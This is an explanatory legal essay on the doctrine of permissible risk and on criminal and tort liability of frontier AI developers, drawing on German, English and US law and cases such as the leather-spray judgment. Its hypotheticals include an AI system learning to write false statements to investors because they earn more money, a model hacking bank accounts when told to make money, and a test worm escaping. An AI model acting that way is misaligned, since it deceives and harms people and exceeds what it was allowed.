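# Permissible risk and the liability of frontier AI developers

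## What is permissible risk, and which forms of liability does it affect?

Driving is lawful, although everyone knows that some careful drivers will kill someone. A driver can keep to the speed limit, watch the road and maintain the brakes, and still hit a child who runs out from between parked cars. Nobody considers the driver a criminal for that, and no legislature bans cars to prevent such deaths.

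Criminal law in Germany, and in countries that follow the German model, has a doctrine called *erlaubtes Risiko*, or permissible risk. A person may carry on a useful activity that puts others at some risk if they take the precautions the law requires. If the risk that remains after those precautions (the residual risk) then leads to harm, the person is not to blame for it. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) holds that the permission covers the harm as well as the activity. It rejects a reading under which people would be allowed to drive but could go to prison if they took every required precaution and still caused harm.

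Courts elsewhere treat drivers leniently without using the German term. Kazis reports in the *Yale Law Journal* that New York's highest court treats a driver's carelessness as criminal only if the conduct was morally blameworthy. Kazis suggests this may be because people see crashes as a necessary consequence of an economy built around the car. The New York rule is more lenient than the German doctrine, which protects only drivers who took due care.

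Frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a position somewhat like the driver's. Their models are useful, but some will eventually do damage, and testing cannot eliminate that risk. If the law treats the damage as the residual risk of a permitted activity, Kızılırmak notes, there may be harm for which no one is liable. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, calls this a "gap of responsibility by design" and warns that victims would have to put up with certain harms without redress. But a criminal law doctrine does not by itself leave victims without redress. It addresses whether a developer deserves blame or punishment, which is a separate question from who should pay for the harm, and people often owe compensation for conduct that does not warrant punishment.

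### Crimes and torts

The state brings a criminal case to punish the defendant, and theories of the purpose of punishment range from retribution to rehabilitation. An injured person brings a civil case, usually to get money. A tort is a civil wrong for which that person can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives tort law at least three purposes: to compensate people for injuries, to deter harmful behaviour and to punish those who wrongfully injure others. Courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the loss itself, only where the defendant behaved egregiously.

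The standard of proof differs too. According to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, a prosecutor there must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a driver's carelessness caused a death. Someone who sues in negligence typically has to prove causation only on the balance of probabilities. A driver whom a jury acquits may therefore still have to pay damages over the same crash.

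An AI model has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and the defendant must be a human being or a company behind it. The Law Commission explains that in England a company is generally guilty of a crime only if the prosecutor can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a natural person, although certain offences have their own rules. Tort law is less demanding, since an employer may be liable for what its employees do carelessly in the course of their work.

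Most crimes require a particular state of mind. A person who uses a coding model to deliberately wreck a hospital's records acts with intent. A person who knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it is reckless. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and someone can be negligent without noticing the danger. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, usually require a more serious failure for criminal negligence than for negligence in tort.

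AI makes intent and recklessness hard to prove. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors unchecked. The system is trained on the results, and it starts producing false statements because they bring in more money. The company did not know of any particular false statement, and it may not have been reckless either if it had not foreseen the risk or had reason to think it very unlikely. Sachoulidou reports a similar doubt about intent, since a developer may know in the abstract that its system could do damage, but that knowledge may be too general to count. Partly for this reason, she expects most criminal cases about AI to be based on negligence. Permissible risk also has most of its effect in negligence, where it limits how much care the criminal law can require.

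### Negligence and the stricter rules

To win a negligence claim in tort, a claimant must ordinarily prove four things. First, the defendant owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Motorists owe this duty to pedestrians and other drivers. Second, the defendant breached the duty, for example by looking at a phone instead of the road. Third, the claimant suffered damage of a kind the courts recognise. Courts normally recognise bodily injury and property damage, but often not purely financial loss. Fourth, the breach caused the damage, meaning that the damage would not have happened without the breach and was reasonably foreseeable.

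The Law Commission applies these elements to a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and whose makers have followed every applicable standard. The robot injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers' better defence is that they took all reasonable precautions. If they did, they breached no duty and owe nothing, however foreseeable the injury was. They could also argue that they had no way to foresee the injury, but the Commission sees a difficulty with this. A claimant need not show that anyone could foresee the exact mechanism, and it might be obvious that a machine moving around a home with a baby in it could hurt the baby somehow.

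That answer closely resembles permissible risk, but it belongs to tort law, and judges reach it through their own reasoning, often by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

Strict liability does not depend on whether a risk was permissible, because the defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Under products liability, the makers and sellers of a defective product are liable for the harm the defect causes. The Congressional Research Service presents products liability as a form of strict liability, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) more accurately describes it as a mixture of strict standards and standards much closer to negligence,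 in proportions that vary by state.

How much of this applies to frontier developers is unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them in the United States. He writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

### How a foundation model reaches the world

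A foundation model is trained on broad data and has many uses, such as chat, coding or acting as an agent. It is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. According to Ramakrishnan, developers start by collecting an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and setting the weights more or less at random. A learning algorithm then repeatedly gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better.

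Programmers write each instruction in ordinary software, whereas training sets a model's weights. Even the model's developers often cannot explain why it produced a given output.

A model at this stage can only continue a text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from checking the answer to a mathematical or coding problem. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, so that it can work as an agent and carry out tasks with many steps rather than only give advice.

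While building a model, developers measure what it can do and how often it misbehaves, then train it further to reduce the misbehaviour. They may still not know everything the model is capable of when they release it, because a little extra training or some added software can make it much better at a task. Safeguards against misuse are also imperfect. Ramakrishnan quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

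The form of release determines how much control the developer has afterwards. Most frontier developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. They can watch for suspicious use, correct faults and cut off users. A developer that posts the weights online permanently gives up these abilities, since anyone can copy the model and train its safeguards away. In return, outside researchers can examine the model closely. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving a model first to those who run critical infrastructure so that they can repair weaknesses in their software before attackers get it.

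Developers can also use a model inside the company without releasing it. This internal deployment serves mainly to speed up AI research, but it still creates risks for outsiders, as does poor security that lets someone steal the model's weights.

### Who is involved

The developer trains the foundation model. A deployer builds it into a product or service, or uses it within an organisation. Ramakrishnan uses "operator" for firms that build on someone else's model. The user gives the model instructions. A bystander is someone who is harmed without having played any of these roles. One company may be developer, deployer and user at once, as in internal deployment.

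In practice the chain can be longer. The Law Commission gives the example of a medical diagnosis system. A healthcare provider hires a contractor, which obtains a foundation model from its developer and fine-tunes it on data that the provider prepared with help from a specialist firm. Another company writes the surrounding software. Doctors use the system, and its errors can harm a patient who may never have heard of the developer. The provider could stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The data firm is far from the patient in the chain but may have greatly influenced the system's behaviour.

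Van der Merwe and his co-authors offer simpler cases, in which the developer might be at fault in different ways:

- Researchers testing a model have it write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the worm escapes from the test environment.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A criminal writes a worm with the help of a model that the developer released without reasonably effective safeguards.

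Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer would plausibly be liable in all three under existing American law if it had failed to take due care. They say a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, whether or not it has a contract with them.

English law looks less favourable to the victim. In 2025 the Law Commission considered it unclear whether the foundation model's developer would owe anything to the patient in its example. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Enyo Law's summary in *Liability in the age of AI*, where harm was foreseeable, courts will often hold liable a careless user or a company that built an application for one narrow purpose, and are less likely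 to hold a foundation model's developer liable. If that is right, a frontier developer in England may escape a negligence claim before anyone examines its precautions.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent that has a 1% chance each year of disrupting a hospital network, which would cause a loss of $2 billion. Two safeguards, A and B, are available, and the developer can add B once it has A. All the figures are invented.

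| Safeguards | Cost per year | Chance of disruption per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% |
| A | $5 million | 0.4% |
| A and B | $5 million for A, a further $6 million for B | 0.2% |

After paying for A, the developer earns $5 million a year from the release.

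## How does criminal law decide that a risk is permitted?

### From railways to a general theory

In 1861 a Munich appeal court reportedly ruled that running a railway was unlawful because trains were dangerous. Kızılırmak, who repeats the story, could not confirm it. If a court did take that view, it cannot have lasted long. As German industry grew, more and more workers faced serious danger in mines and factories. In the last quarter of the century the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, heard many cases of negligent killing and injury in industrial plants, most involving inadequate safety equipment. Lawyers needed a way to distinguish a factory owner who had saved money on machine guards from one who had done everything possible but whose worker still died.

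Carl Ludwig von Bar was probably the first legal scholar to describe the problem, in 1871 (quoted in Ibold 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*). He wrote that some dangerous businesses, such as a large gasworks or a railway, are necessary for life, although statistics show that over the years people will probably die because of them, "and not only those who voluntarily take part". Because he included people who had not volunteered, he was not relying on consent. Someone living next to the gasworks, unlike a miner who accepts the dangers of the mine in return for wages, had not agreed to the risk.

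In 1895, Alexander Löffler proposed that the law should permit a risky act if the public interest in it outweighs the risk. Two years later, the Reichsgericht considered the case of a coachman whose horse had a habit of catching the reins under its tail. The court observed that people do countless things every day that anyone can see might injure or kill somebody else. Karl Binding, writing around 1918, called this by-product of human action "risk". He argued that people can avoid such risks only by not acting, so the law should not blame them for the risks alone.

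Hans Welzel gave the idea a broader basis in 1939 with his theory of social adequacy. On this theory, conduct that a community has long accepted as normal is not criminal, even if it fits the wording of an offence. For example, a postman who accepts a New Year's gift fits the wording of the offence of taking a benefit as a public official, but nobody thinks he should be prosecuted. Welzel treated permissible risk as a special case of social adequacy, in which the accepted conduct is more dangerous to other people. He thought social life would come to a standstill if the law permitted no such risks.

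Critics found custom a poor guide because there is no objective test for which customs count, and because a theory that excuses whatever a society is used to might excuse widespread abuses. Kızılırmak also distinguishes social adequacy from permissible risk more sharply than Welzel did. Social adequacy gives a reason for allowing a risk, whereas "permissible risk" only means that the law allows it. Custom also offers little guidance on a technology that is only a few years old.

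Most modern German textbooks place permitted risk within a theory called objective attribution. Under this theory, harm counts as a person's doing only if they created a risk that the law disapproves of and that risk materialised in the harm. Someone who created only a permitted risk therefore did not, in the legal sense, bring about the death or injury, even if it would not have happened without them.

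Because the same risk must materialise, breaking a rule does not by itself establish guilt for a harm the rule was not meant to prevent. Ibold gives the example of a ban on overtaking at junctions. The Federal Court of Justice held that the ban exists to protect traffic coming in from the side, not the car being overtaken. If a driver breaks the ban and hits the overtaken car, the breach does not by itself show that the driver exceeded the permitted risk towards that car. Similarly, if an AI developer skipped a required test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model then disrupted a hospital network, the skipped test would not establish the developer's guilt for the disruption.

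German courts reach these results without using the term "permissible risk". According to Ibold, the term belongs to the academic literature, but judges do the same weighing when they assess due care. When a court in Aachen ended the prosecution over thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, it weighed the manufacturer's interests against those of the patients and the drug's therapeutic value to the public.

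### The conditions

No German statute lists the conditions for a permitted risk. The literature supports roughly these five:

1. The activity is useful to society.
2. The precautions match the current state of science and technology, as far as one can reasonably demand.
3. Nobody can reasonably remove the remaining risk without giving up the activity.
4. There is no sign that the precautions have stopped working.
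5. The person responsible keeps watching for new dangers and acts on them.

Slovakia is unusual in having a statute on permissible risk. Section 27 of its Penal Code, which Kızılırmak quotes, covers socially beneficial activity in production and research. The person must act in line with the current state of knowledge, and the benefit must be impossible to achieve without the risk. The risk is not permitted if the result is evidently disproportionate to it, or if the activity clearly breaches regulations, the public interest, "principles of humanity" or good morals. These exceptions are so broad that a Slovak judge probably has as much discretion as a German one.

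**Usefulness.** Kızılırmak adapts a scheme by a German scholar, Schömig, that grades activities by their value to society and by their risk. The grade of risk depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Large harm with a low or medium probability counts as a high risk. Large harm with a high or unknown probability counts as an unacceptable one. The scheme then assigns a level of care:

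| Activity | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless or disapproved | Regular care | Increased care | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Customary | Minimal care | Regular care | Increased care | Prohibited |
| Useful | Minimal care | Regular care | Increased care | Prohibited |
| Necessary | Minimal care | Minimal care | Increased care | Increased care or prohibited |

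"Prohibited" here means prohibited unless someone finds a way to lower the risk. The rows for customary and useful activities are identical, so usefulness matters less than one might expect. Considering it does rule out pointless dangers, such as walking a predator in a public place, and society may accept somewhat more risk from activities it cannot do without. But a business that is merely useful may not take fewer precautions for that reason.

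**Precautions.** German technical law distinguishes between the generally accepted rules of a trade and a stricter standard, the state of science and technology. Kızılırmak argues that AI developers should meet the stricter standard, because generally accepted rules for AI hardly exist yet. A person's duties also depend on what they know. A company whose researchers have discovered a weakness in their own model cannot defend itself by saying that the rest of the industry had not noticed it.

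The law requires more care as technology improves. In 2012 a driver near Aschaffenburg fell ill at the wheel, and the car's lane-keeping system kept it on the road until it struck and killed a mother and her son. At that time no system was in place to detect that the driver was incapacitated and take over. Some cars now do this, so a manufacturer that left out such a system today might have to explain why.

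The cost of safety measures limits how much safety criminal law requires. *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (Universität Würzburg, 2019), a short paper on criminal liability for software faults, bases the standard on what a careful manufacturer would have decided after weighing the risks to users against the price of more safety. The more important the threatened interests, the more the manufacturer must spend. In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a much higher bar for nuclear power stations, accepting the residual risk only if a harmful event was practically impossible by the standards of current science and technology. That decision concerned reactor licensing, not criminal guilt, but it shows how little risk the law may tolerate when an accident would be catastrophic.

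Written standards help define the required precautions, but complying with them is not always enough. Ibold discusses a civil case about a zinc spray whose maker had printed the prescribed warning on the can. That warning covered the propellant gas, but the injury came from the product the gas forced out. Complying with the rule about the gas did not show that the maker had dealt with the danger from the product.

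Nobody can guarantee a chemical plant against every accident or find every bug in a large program, so the law could demand the complete absence of risk only by banning the activity. But Kızılırmak also reports the principle that a manufacturer may not normally sell a product with a known danger if nobody knows how to avoid it. A residual risk that the manufacturer has measured is, in a sense, such a danger. The difference between a permitted residual risk and a prohibited danger must lie in how large the danger is and what society gets in return. Courts would then have to do the same weighing that the conditions were supposed to organise.

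A risk that is normally permitted may stop being permitted when there are signs that something is going wrong. A driver overtaking a motorcycle may assume that its rider will keep a straight line, unless the rider is visibly wobbling. Similarly, Ibold says that a driver who keeps to the speed limit may still be at fault if an escaped cow is crossing the road. Sachoulidou applies this idea to AI and says that lawmakers and courts should re-examine whether a risk is permitted once people can no longer justifiably trust the precautions against it.

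How far obeying the rules keeps a risk permitted is controversial. On one view that Kızılırmak reports, a driver who travels slowly and obeys every traffic rule stays within the permitted risk even if he thinks a pedestrian will probably step out. That seems hard to accept. The rules allow a certain speed because drivers usually do not know who is about to step into the road, but this driver believes that a pedestrian probably will.

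**Monitoring.** The Würzburg paper describes monitoring as a kind of return for the exemption. The law accepts that some faults will get through, but the manufacturer, who profits from the sales, must keep observing the product and protect customers and third parties when new dangers emerge. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, extends the duty to dangers the manufacturer could have recognised, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving complaints unread. The right response is not always obvious for software because, as the Würzburg paper notes, a public warning about a security hole can attract attackers.

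### The leather-spray case

The leading German case on what a manufacturer must do after selling a product concerned a leather spray. One company made it, and two subsidiaries sold it. Reports of injuries began to arrive in late autumn 1980 (Kirsch 2010, in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*). Users had difficulty breathing, coughs and fevers, and some developed fluid in the lungs. The company changed the recipe in early 1981, but the reports continued. In mid-April it briefly stopped production and sales.

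The company's investigations had not identified a toxic ingredient. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the managing directors decided to improve the warnings on the cans and to order a recall only if further tests revealed a real defect in the product. More people fell ill, and the state prosecuted the directors.

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) upheld most of the convictions in its 1990 leather-spray judgment (*Lederspray-Urteil*), which deals first with causation. The prosecution had never shown which substance made people ill, but the court held that this did not matter as long as the trial court could rule out every cause other than the spray.

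The court also held that anyone who puts a product on the market must act to prevent harm if, contrary to consumers' legitimate expectations, its normal use endangers their health. For the leather spray, this meant recalling cans already in the shops. Each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall, so none could escape liability by arguing that the others would have voted against it. The directors also argued about cost, but Ibold quotes the court's reply that protecting consumers' health took priority over economic considerations.

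Selling the spray was lawful at first because the company had reason to believe that normal use was safe. After the reports, it no longer had that reason, even though nobody could yet explain the injuries. Each further week of sales was a new decision, made with more knowledge. The directors were therefore convicted of negligent injury in the earlier cases and of intentional injury in cases after the May meeting, because by then they knew the spray might injure people and kept selling it.

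A single complaint about a cough would presumably not have been enough to require a recall. The directors had received a series of similar reports, some of them serious, and the reports continued after a change of recipe. The court did not set a number of reports at which a manufacturer must recall its product, and it is hard to see how it could have.

The case also left unclear where the duty to recall comes from. In German law a person who creates a danger through wrongful conduct must prevent the resulting harm, but if the first sales were permitted, it is hard to see why they were wrongful. The BGH answered that creating a legally disapproved danger to consumers was enough, even if the directors had not been careless when they first sold the spray. Critics thought this came close to declaring a permitted act wrongful in hindsight. Treating monitoring as a condition of the exemption avoids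 the problem. On this view, the directors did nothing wrong by selling the spray in 1980, but they were permitted to sell it only if they would act should it turn out to be dangerous.

### No offence, or a justified one?

German lawyers examine a suspected crime in three stages. They ask whether the conduct meets the definition of an offence, whether it was unlawful or had a justification such as self-defence, and whether the person was culpable. Scholars disagree about which stage permissible risk belongs to.

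The prevailing view places permissible risk in the definition of the offence. A driver who took due care was not negligent, so there is nothing to justify. Defenders of this view add that treating permissible risk as a justification is contradictory, because nobody can breach the duty of care and stay within the permitted risk at the same time. Others, including many older writers, do treat it as a justification, as one application of the principle that a person may damage a lesser interest to protect a greater one. Slovak writers take this position on section 27.

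In an ordinary negligence case the defendant goes free either way, and Ibold concludes that the classification makes no difference to how much care a company owes. It could matter in less ordinary cases:

- **Resistance by the victim.** A justification gives a person the right to do what would otherwise be an offence, and others have to put up with it. Suppose a pedestrian damages a careful driver's car to avoid being run over. Opponents of the justification view argue that it would deprive him of the defences of self-defence and necessity. If the driver has merely committed no offence, the pedestrian has no duty to submit to the danger.
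- **Endangerment offences.** These punish the creation of a danger whether or not harm follows. Objective attribution links a person to a harmful result, so according to one view that Kızılırmak reports, permissible risk cannot apply where the offence requires no result. A legislature that made it a crime to release a dangerous AI model would then have to write the permission into the offence, for example by punishing only releases "without adequate safeguards".
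- **Intentional harm.** Some scholars say that if the law permits a risk, it permits it whatever the person was thinking. Others reply that someone who could avoid a harm, thinks it probable and deliberately causes it always breaches a duty. Welzel himself warned in 1939 that clever criminals might use permitted risks as cover, and he wanted courts to convict them of intentional crimes.

Manfred Maiwald made a more basic criticism. He argued that once scholars had extended the concept from gasworks to surgery, sport and everyday life, it no longer explained why a particular risk was allowed. In his view, the reasons lay in the weighing of benefits and harms, and "permissible risk" was just a label for the result. Some scholars would therefore drop the concept. Ibold keeps it for technology, where she thinks it describes a real and recurring conflict between those who profit from an innovation,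 those who benefit from using it and those it may hurt. Her defence is reasonable, but most of Maiwald's criticism still applies, because a court that calls a risk permitted still has to show how it weighed the benefits and harms.

Fateh-Moghadam rejects criminal liability without fault for harm caused by AI. In his view, punishment reaffirms a rule that someone has broken, and a person who takes a permitted risk hasn't broken one. This will persuade readers who share his theory of punishment, but those who mainly want to deter harm need a further argument, such as that the threat of prison for blameless accidents would drive people out of useful work.

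### The hospital example

The developer of the invented coding agent has to decide whether to pay for safeguards A and B. If the agent then disrupts a hospital network, the $2 billion loss alone would not support a negligence charge in Germany because, according to the Würzburg paper, careless damage to property and careless computer sabotage are not crimes there. A prosecutor would ordinarily need an injured or dead patient, and would have to charge individuals, because German criminal law does not punish companies, although the authorities can fine them. So suppose the disruption delays treatment and several patients die.

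A coding agent is useful, but in Schömig's scheme a low probability of large harm is a high risk, which calls for increased care. Safeguard A costs $5 million and lowers the expected financial loss by $12 million a year, so a developer that released the agent without it would clearly be taking a risk that is not permitted.

Safeguard B is a harder case because it costs $6 million and lowers the expected loss by only $4 million. It would also turn the developer's yearly profit of $5 million into a loss of $1 million. If only money were at stake, a careful developer might reasonably stop at A. But if the $2 billion does not include the patients' lives, the comparison leaves out the harm that matters most in criminal law. Schömig's scheme requires as much care as possible when the risk is high, and B is possible. The leather-spray judgment also gives little weight to profits, but the directors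 in that case already knew of injuries, so it does not settle how much a developer must spend before any have occurred. A German court would probably expect the developer to adopt B or keep the agent away from hospital networks.

Even with B, the risk is 1 in 500 each year. That would be far too high for a nuclear power station, where harm must be practically impossible, but it might be acceptable for a new medicine that saves many lives. The doctrine has no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and the outcome depends heavily on which comparison the court finds appropriate.

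Now suppose the developer installs both safeguards, and a few months later users publish a way to switch them off. The chance of disruption goes back to 1%. Once the developer knows or should know this, it can no longer rely on the 0.2% chance that made the release acceptable. It must repair the safeguards, restrict the agent or withdraw it, and it should not wait to understand exactly how the method works.

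A developer can do this within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, but cannot do it at all once it has posted the weights online. It is then in a worse position than the leather-spray company, which could at least have asked shops to send back the cans. A developer planning to publish a model's weights therefore seems to need precautions that would be good enough without any later correction.

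### The American version

American criminal law has no separate doctrine of permissible risk. The closest equivalent is in section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Disregarding or failing to perceive the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to him.

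The word "unjustifiable" requires the weighing that German lawyers do under permissible risk. The drafters gave the example of a surgeon who knows that an operation will very likely kill the patient, but performs it because the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless. He lacks the required state of mind, so there is no offence to justify, as in the prevailing German view. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable.

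The main difference is that the Code requires a gross deviation, whereas in Germany ordinary carelessness is enough for negligent killing. A developer that installed safeguard A but decided against B might therefore face prosecution in Germany, but an American jury seems very unlikely to call that decision a gross deviation. It might do so if the developer had left out A as well. The Code also sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", so it is unclear whether the severity of the possible harm makes a 0.4% chance substantial.

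The Code has no express duty to monitor a product, but warnings still matter because they change what the defendant knows. A developer that should have noticed the danger but did not is at most negligent. If it has read the reports and leaves the agent running, it may be reckless. German law has no category of recklessness between negligence and intent, which is why the leather-spray directors' liability changed directly from negligence to intent. The Code also has a general offence of recklessly endangering another person, which covers conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury, so those who kept the agent running after such reports could be guilty before any patient was harmed. German law has endangerment offences only for particular fields, such as road traffic and medical devices.

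## Can the doctrine cover systems whose makers cannot predict their behaviour?

When von Bar defended the gasworks in 1871, people knew roughly how a gasworks could kill someone. Leaking gas could explode or poison people, and an owner could list these dangers and take precautions against each. A developer whose system learned its behaviour from data may be almost certain that the system will one day do something harmful, but not know what.

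Unpredictable systems are awkward for criminal law, because a person is negligent only if they could have foreseen the harm. If nobody could have foreseen it, the developer was not negligent and does not need the doctrine of permissible risk. The developer needs the doctrine only when the harm was foreseeable, to explain why it was allowed to take the risk.

### How a tested system can still surprise its makers

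Gless and Wohlers (2019) give an example in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte*. Engineers train a lane-keeping system to recognise the yellow-orange lane markings at roadworks. They label images by hand, train the system until it makes few errors, check it against separate data and then freeze it so that it learns nothing more. It also does well on test tracks and in trial drives. After the cars go on sale, accidents accumulate at roadworks. The cause might be that direct sunlight on patched asphalt produces a shade that the sensor mistakes for lane paint, so the car swerves.

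The engineers knew that the system would sometimes misread a road, but not that it would misread patched asphalt in the sun. Gless and Wohlers call this "foreseeable unforeseeability". It can also arise when connected systems affect one another, or when a human and a machine share a task. Gless and Wohlers think it is inseparable from the usefulness of such products, which comes from adapting to each situation without anyone having to specify every response in advance.

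### Never negligent, or always?

One could conclude that the makers of such systems are never negligent, because a negligence charge concerns a particular injury and nobody could have predicted that injury. Supporters of this view add that society wants these innovations and should not punish the people who produce them. Gless and Wohlers reply that this would move the risk of innovation onto customers and even passers-by. They are also unconvinced that someone who releases a product they cannot reliably control can use its unpredictability as an excuse. Kızılırmak repeats a comparison from the German literature with a zoo director who lets a tiger out and, when it injures someone, blames the unpredictable nature of tigers.

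The opposite conclusion is that releasing such a system is always negligent if it leads to harm, because anyone who releases it has to expect anything, which makes every kind of damage foreseeable. Gless and Wohlers object that this would in effect bring strict liability into criminal law. Makers would face punishment for every injury their products caused, and would probably stop making them. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, people would then die in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

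Much of this disagreement comes from how specifically each side describes the harm. Nobody could have foreseen that the car would swerve on patched asphalt in sunlight, but they could have foreseen that it would leave its lane and hit someone. German courts use a fairly general description. According to Kızılırmak, they require only that the final outcome was foreseeable, not the steps that led to it, unless the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it even with due care. Kızılırmak therefore treats a self-driving car hitting someone as a typical risk. If the car's software malfunctioned and broke into a bank's computers, that would be an atypical risk and, without special knowledge, unforeseeable.

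Sachoulidou sets a more demanding test, in which guilt depends on whether the particular person could foresee the violation in the concrete circumstances. She argues that no one should be held negligent for an event that a system's own learning made unpredictable, except someone with a legal duty to supervise the learning and stop the system if it becomes dangerous. She doubts that even these supervisors would often be convicted, because those who mostly watch a screen may have little real control or too little time to act.

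Her test protects people from punishment for bad luck, but it could reward ignorance. Citing Giannini and Kwik's comparison of how countries apply criminal law to AI, she notes that users may avoid learning about their systems if that knowledge makes them easier to convict. Developers would have the same reason to test less. Kızılırmak's approach deals with this better because it gives makers a duty to research how their systems can fail, so they cannot excuse themselves by not knowing what reasonable research would have revealed.

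Hindsight may distort how judges apply a general test. Kızılırmak suggests that before 2015, nobody could reasonably have expected the programmers of a robot vacuum cleaner to foresee that it might pull someone's hair. After it happened, the risk looked obvious. Gless and Wohlers point out that criminal courts nearly always assess a danger after the event, when almost any risk can seem unacceptable. They want judges to ask which risks were acceptable beforehand.

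Courts describe harm in general terms, so most injuries from AI will count as foreseeable. Courts will therefore acquit few developers on the ground that the harm was unforeseeable, and the outcome will usually depend on whether the risk was permitted.

### A short period without criminal liability

Gless and Wohlers reject both extreme conclusions and weigh the risks of each product against its benefits. They want the legislature to define, at least in outline, what care is required. They would not let individual cars keep teaching themselves on public roads, except to adapt within clearly defined safety margins. The manufacturer would collect data from the whole fleet, evaluate it and send out updates. They would let an online translation service, or a household assistant that controls the lights and blinds, learn much more during use.

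They also consider accidents that happen before anyone understands what is wrong. After a carefully built product goes on the market, the first signs of an excessive risk may for a short time be too weak to call for an update or a recall. Harm during that period is not a crime if the manufacturer is observing the product properly, documenting and combining the reports it receives, and responding promptly. In the roadworks example, the first crash would probably lead to no conviction, but a conviction would become possible once the crashes formed a pattern and the manufacturer did not react.

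This fits the leather-spray case, where the directors' legal position worsened with each report of injury. It also leaves people harmed in the early accidents to bear their own losses, although Gless and Wohlers suggest that strict liability in civil law might cover this period.

Deciding when the period starts is harder. Gless and Wohlers themselves find it almost arbitrary to treat the first delivery as a turning point for a product that everyone knows will need updates. But if each update counted as a new launch, a developer that updated its model every month might be free of criminal liability for most of the year. A sensible court would probably look at whether the update had created a new and unknown danger, and would not restart the period for a fault that was already causing complaints.

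### The Aschaffenburg accident

In the 2012 accident near Aschaffenburg, the lane-keeping system worked as its designers intended when the driver fell ill, unlike the system in the roadworks example. Keeping the car in its lane was part of the problem, because without the system the car might have left the road earlier.

The public prosecutor reportedly said nobody could expect every vehicle to have every safety measure. Kızılırmak also thinks the manufacturer probably met its duty of care by the technical standards of the time, but calls this debatable. Gless and Wohlers cite the prosecutors' order when discussing a similar scenario, in which a car drives on into a crowd after its driver has a heart attack. They ask whether people might have to accept such deaths as a misfortune, part of the general risk of life, rather than the manufacturer's doing. They expect the answer to be yes in only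 a narrow group of cases.

Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal law professor in Würzburg who supervised the dissertation on which Kızılırmak's book is based, has done much to apply permissible risk to automated driving. As Kızılırmak reports his argument, automated cars will almost certainly kill some people, but the manufacturer is not negligent when this happens if it has done everything reasonable to minimise harm, the law allows the cars on the road, and they reduce traffic deaths overall.

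Hilgendorf applies the doctrine even to a car that cannot avoid a collision and can only affect whom it hits. Its makers should program it to minimise the number of innocent victims. Killing an uninvolved person remains unlawful, but a manufacturer that took all reasonable measures to prevent such emergencies is not negligent.

Another German scholar, Engländer, objects that permissible risk covers only harm that due care could not have avoided, whereas different programming would have saved this particular victim. Kızılırmak thinks this misreads Hilgendorf, whose argument concerns collision avoidance as a whole. Real emergencies also rarely involve a choice between two certain deaths. A car may have a 30% chance of killing a child if it swerves slightly and a 60% chance if it continues straight, with smaller risks to its passengers and to people on the pavement.

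Schuster also argues that nobody knows beforehand who will be in a car's path, so software that reduces the total number of victims reduces everyone's risk, including that of the person it eventually hits. This is a good reason to permit automated cars, but it applies only if the people exposed to the new risk are also the people the technology makes safer.

### Has society accepted the risks?

Sachoulidou accepts that criminal law will sometimes find nobody responsible. If no one can link the harm to a particular person's mistake, she thinks it better to admit the gap than to convict whichever human happened to be involved. Criminal law has never covered every kind of harm. But this gap is narrow and exists because the prosecution cannot prove causation or guilt. Permissible risk goes further, since it can protect a developer even when it is clear how its model caused the harm.

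She is more doubtful about that step. The doctrine requires a view on how much risk society should tolerate, and in 2024 she thought it was too early to form one, because neither the use of AI systems nor their risks had become normal. People had lived with cars for decades before lawyers called the risks of traffic ordinary.

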